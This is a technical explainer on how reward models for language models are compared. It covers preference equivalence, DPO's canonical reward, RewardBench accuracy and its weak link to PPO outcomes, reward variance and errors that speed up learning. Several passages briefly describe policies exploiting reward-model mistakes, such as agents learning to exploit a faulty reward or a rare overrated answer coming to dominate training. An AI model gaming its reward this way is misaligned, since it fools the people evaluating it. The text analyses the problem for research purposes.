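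Ranking trajectories can't reveal a fault in a reward if none of the trajectories contains it. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different kinds of behaviour, which they generate with agents partly trained on various reward functions. The most revealing trajectories would probably come from agents trained on the reward under test, since those agents learn to exploit its mistakes. But this requires training a policy for every candidate reward, which direct comparison was meant to avoid.

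## How are the reward models of language models compared?

Developers mostly compare the reward models of language models by accuracy, which is how often a reward model gives the highest score to the best of two or more responses. Accuracy is a fairly good guide to how well a reward model will pick the best of several responses, but a weaker guide to how well it will train a language model. No published work appears to apply EPIC or STARC to reward models that score text responses, although both distances become much simpler in this setting.

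### What preferences leave open

A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a score r(x, y). It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a number instead of text. It is trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another AI system has chosen the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues applied to video clips, predicts these choices using only the gap between the two scores. The higher-scoring response is predicted to be chosen 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2.

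Adding any function f(x) of the prompt to the scores leaves the gaps between responses to the same prompt unchanged. The preference data contain only comparisons between such responses, so f(x) can't be inferred from them, and its value may differ for every prompt. For example, two reward models predict exactly the same preferences if one scores two proofs 5 and 4 and two poems 1 and 0, while the other scores the proofs 1 and 0 and the poems 5 and 4.

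In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt x. Adding f(x) is a form of potential shaping in which the prompt is the starting state, the response ends the episode, and the potential of the prompt is −f(x).

They also prove that f(x) doesn't affect the best policy under the usual training objective, which is the average score minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. The reference is normally the language model as it was before this training. The best policy is

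π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to 1. Adding f(x) to the scores multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), so the policy stays the same.

Solving this equation for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so dropping it gives an equivalent reward function. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, for a given β and a reference model that gives every response a nonzero probability, each equivalence class contains exactly one function of this form, so the form is canonical. If two responses score 1 and 0, β is 1 and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their canonical scores are 0.38 and −0.62. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this form into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model on the preferences without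 a separate reward model.

Comparing raw scores can make equivalent reward models look different. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data gave scores for the same response with variances of 3 to 14. Some of this variation may be harmless. If one model scores two responses 5 and 4 and another scores them 1 and 0, the variance for each response is 8, but the models are equivalent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) avoids the problem by subtracting from each score the average over a batch of responses sampled for the same prompt.

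### Why the optimiser matters

Scaling the rewards never changes how policies rank by expected return, but it changes the result of training with a KL penalty. In the example with scores of 1 and 0, the best policy gives the better response 73% of the time. Doubling the scores raises this to 88%, and doubling β as well restores the original policy. The EPIC distance between the original and doubled scores is zero, but a developer who swaps one for the other without adjusting β will get a different language model.

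Best-of-n sampling depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses to each prompt. Changing the scores of three responses from 3, 2 and 0 to 100, 2 and 0 has no effect on which one is selected. Under a KL penalty with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, the same change raises the optimal policy's probability of the first response from 71% to almost 100%.

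| How the system uses the scores | Changes that don't affect the result |
|---|---|
| Training with a KL penalty, to the optimum | Adding f(x) |
| Training without a penalty, to the optimum | Any change that keeps the same top-scoring responses for each prompt |
| Best-of-n sampling | Any increasing transformation, which may differ between prompts |

These results assume that training reaches the optimum, but real training usually stops earlier, and then even f(x) can matter. Rafailov and colleagues point out that without a suitable term to offset f(x), the training updates can be very noisy, which makes learning unstable.

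### Accuracy benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used benchmark for reward models. Each test item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one, and the reward model passes if it scores the chosen response higher. Adding a prompt-dependent term f(x) to the reward, or multiplying the reward by a positive constant, doesn't change the result. The test also doesn't require a true reward, only a judgement about which response is better.

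*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts come from real users' conversations and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of the six subject areas, the reward model must pick one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The best model in the paper averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

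The sixth area, Ties, also measures the size of the gaps between scores. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers. A reward model does well on this test if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gaps among the correct ones. Scores of 5 for red, 4 for green and 1 for brown would pass. Scores of 5, 2 and 1 would rank the answers correctly but would encourage a language model to say "red" every time.

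Popular benchmarks can leak into training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) mentions that the makers of one leading reward model removed 4,957 preference pairs from its training data because they overlapped with *RewardBench* prompts.

Newer benchmarks cover cases that general tests leave out. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on preferences that depend on the user, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) tests them on long research reports.

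### How well accuracy predicts results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on copies of a dataset in which they had randomly reversed different shares of the preferences. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as attempts to learn it, which gave 90 pairs. They then optimised a language model for each reward model and measured how much of the possible gain in true reward each language model achieved.

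Across ten reward models, accuracy on *RewardBench* had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Models with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. The ten models differed only in random label noise, whereas real reward models differ in their data, design and systematic errors, so accuracy may predict results less well in practice.

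Wen and colleagues also analyzed the case where a learned score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the reward model has 75% accuracy, the true reward rises on average by half as much as the learned score. At 90% accuracy, it rises by about 90% as much. The actual models didn't always follow this pattern. Increasing n in best-of-n selection hardly ever lowered the true score with one choice of true reward, but lowered it for nearly every learned model with another, even though the accuracies were similar.

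The correlation is higher in Malik and colleagues' test of best-of-16 sampling. They used 113 reward models to pick responses to questions on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other subjects. The models' average scores on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on these tasks. The reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely.

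The same benchmark was much less useful for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with each of 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores somewhat predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of similar quality, provided they shared the language model's base model and their training prompts matched those used in PPO. When either differed, the results were much worse, and some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the language model at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the top scorer.

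Other comparisons show that benchmark scores can be misleading. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, those with higher *RewardBench* scores tended to give worse results after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *R-Align* (2026) compares two reward models that give written judgements and had similar accuracy on three benchmarks. The language models trained with them both earned steadily higher rewards, but one kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, while the other's performance collapsed.

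### Accurate models that teach slowly

One reason for the weak link with reinforcement learning is that accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The algorithms in these experiments are policy gradient methods, which make a response more likely if it scores above the language model's current average. In a simple model where each response has its own adjustable parameter, the parameter rises at a rate of

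(probability of the response) × (its score − the average score).

Two reward models can rank responses equally accurately but lead to different learning speeds. Suppose a language model is equally likely to give either of two responses. If a reward model scores them 1 and 0, the parameter for the better response initially rises at a rate of 0.25. If the scores are 0.51 and 0.50, the rate is 0.0025, so learning starts 100 times more slowly.

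In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this. They define reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores across the language model's own responses to a prompt. The training time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every comparison wrong, if the inaccurate one gives a much higher score to a single good response.

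Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix the example of 0.51 and 0.50. It wouldn't help if a reward model's scores had to stay between −1 and 1 and gibberish that the language model never writes already took up most of that range. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

Five reward models were trained for a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, each with a different proportion of the language model's own responses in its training data. A larger, existing reward model stood in for the true reward. A sixth reward model kept the true scores in the same order but with smaller gaps between them. The table shows three of the five trained models, the true reward and the sixth model.

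| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's responses | Accuracy on responses from a standard dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the language model's responses | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on the standard dataset | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

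The language model learned much more slowly from the reward with smaller gaps than from less accurate reward models. For about the first two passes through the data, training on one of the learned models even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training on learned rewards, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy averaged over the two kinds of response. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm, because there were only six reward models and one was the artificial case of perfect accuracy with low variance. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain, so both seem to matter.

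Variance also depends on the language model, because different language models give different responses. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with each of four public reward models and found that the best reward model depended on the language model, which a single leaderboard can't show. But they prove that for best-of-n sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is optimal whatever its variance.

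### Errors that help

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show that some mistakes in a reward function can speed up learning. In their example, the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1. If the mediocre response starts out much more common than the best one, training first moves almost all the probability to the mediocre response. The average score is then close to 0.8, the best response is very rare, and progress nearly stops. With a reward function that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the language model moves directly to the best response and avoids this delay.

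An EPIC-like distance would count this helpful error as a large one. With one response of each kind and equal weights, changing the 0.8 to −1 puts the two reward functions 0.46 apart, compared with 0.71 for unrelated functions. Shang and colleagues object that research on reward distances ignores the effects on policy gradient training, where a change to the reward can alter the ordering of policies without doing harm, or slow learning even though it preserves the ordering. The objection is fair when a distance is used to predict the results of a short training run, because the theorems behind EPIC and STARC concern how much return a policy can lose, not how quickly an algorithm will find a good policy.

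Limited training also reduces the danger from rare mistakes. In the earlier example of an overrated answer that appears one time in a million, the optimal policy under a KL penalty gives that answer over 99% of the time. But Shang and colleagues prove that errors on sufficiently rare responses hardly affect policy gradient training of a given length. This guarantee weakens quickly as training continues, because the probability below which a response is rare enough shrinks exponentially.

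They used these ideas to adjust the accuracy measure. Their version doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if the rejected responses all score below the language model's average, since training won't make such responses more common. They tested it with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

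### Could EPIC or STARC be used?

The uses of EPIC closest to language models are in simulated control, such as the comparison of reward code in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. STARC's formula can be applied to language models, however. When the response is a single action that ends the episode, STARC's value-adjusted form is the response's score minus the average score of a fixed policy's responses to the same prompt. The reference model can serve as the fixed policy. There is no next-state redistribution to remove, because the prompt and response determine the outcome. A tester could sample 16 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, subtract each prompt's average and correlate the results, which takes only 16,000 scores from each reward model. EPIC would also subtract an average for each prompt, but it draws its random actions without regard to the state, so most of the responses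 in that average would be unrelated to the prompt.

Wen and colleagues tried something similar with five responses per prompt. The Pearson correlation between learned and true scores had a rank correlation of 0.663 with best-of-n results and 0.685 with PPO results. For accuracy on the same responses, the rank correlations were 0.656 and 0.671. These differences are no larger than the reported uncertainty, so there is little sign that an EPIC-like measure would predict the results much better than accuracy on the same data. But these reward models differed only in label noise, and a distance might be more useful for models with systematic faults.

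The next obstacle is coverage, because there are so many possible responses that any sample will miss almost all of them. This is a much bigger problem for reinforcement learning than for best-of-n sampling, which makes a response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model. If the tester samples from that model, the constant K in EPIC's regret bound is therefore at most n for best-of-n. But the bound is still loose. For n = 16 and a distance of 0.1, the loss could be as high as 6.4 standard deviations of the true score by the argument behind the bound, while picking the best of 16 normally distributed scores gains only about 1.8.

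With a KL penalty, the increase can be far larger. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their main PPO runs. If scores range from 0 to 1, the best policy for that β can make a response up to e²⁰, or almost 500 million, times as likely as it was under the reference model. A response too rare for any tester to see in a sample could then become common.

Developers have no true reward to compare a reward model against, so they usually train a language model with it and ask people to judge the responses. As *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, the reward model also learned from human approval, so the judges can make the same mistakes. If people approve of a convincing wrong answer, the reward model will learn to score it highly, and the judges may approve of it too.

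Wen, Razin and Shang all used another reward model in place of the true reward. The substitute gives any response a numerical score, so a tester could calculate a distance, but a small distance might only mean that both models have the same faults. Agreement is particularly weak evidence if the models learned from the same data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* notes that two of its five reward models have related training data.

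Reward models' rankings can also be closer to one another than to people's rankings. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how reward models rank answers to the question of what single thing, person or concept is the greatest ever. The average Kendall's tau was 0.55 between pairs of reward models, but 0.29 between the models and a ranking based on people's votes. Part of that gap may arise because people voted on a website that showed them pictures and used a slightly different question.
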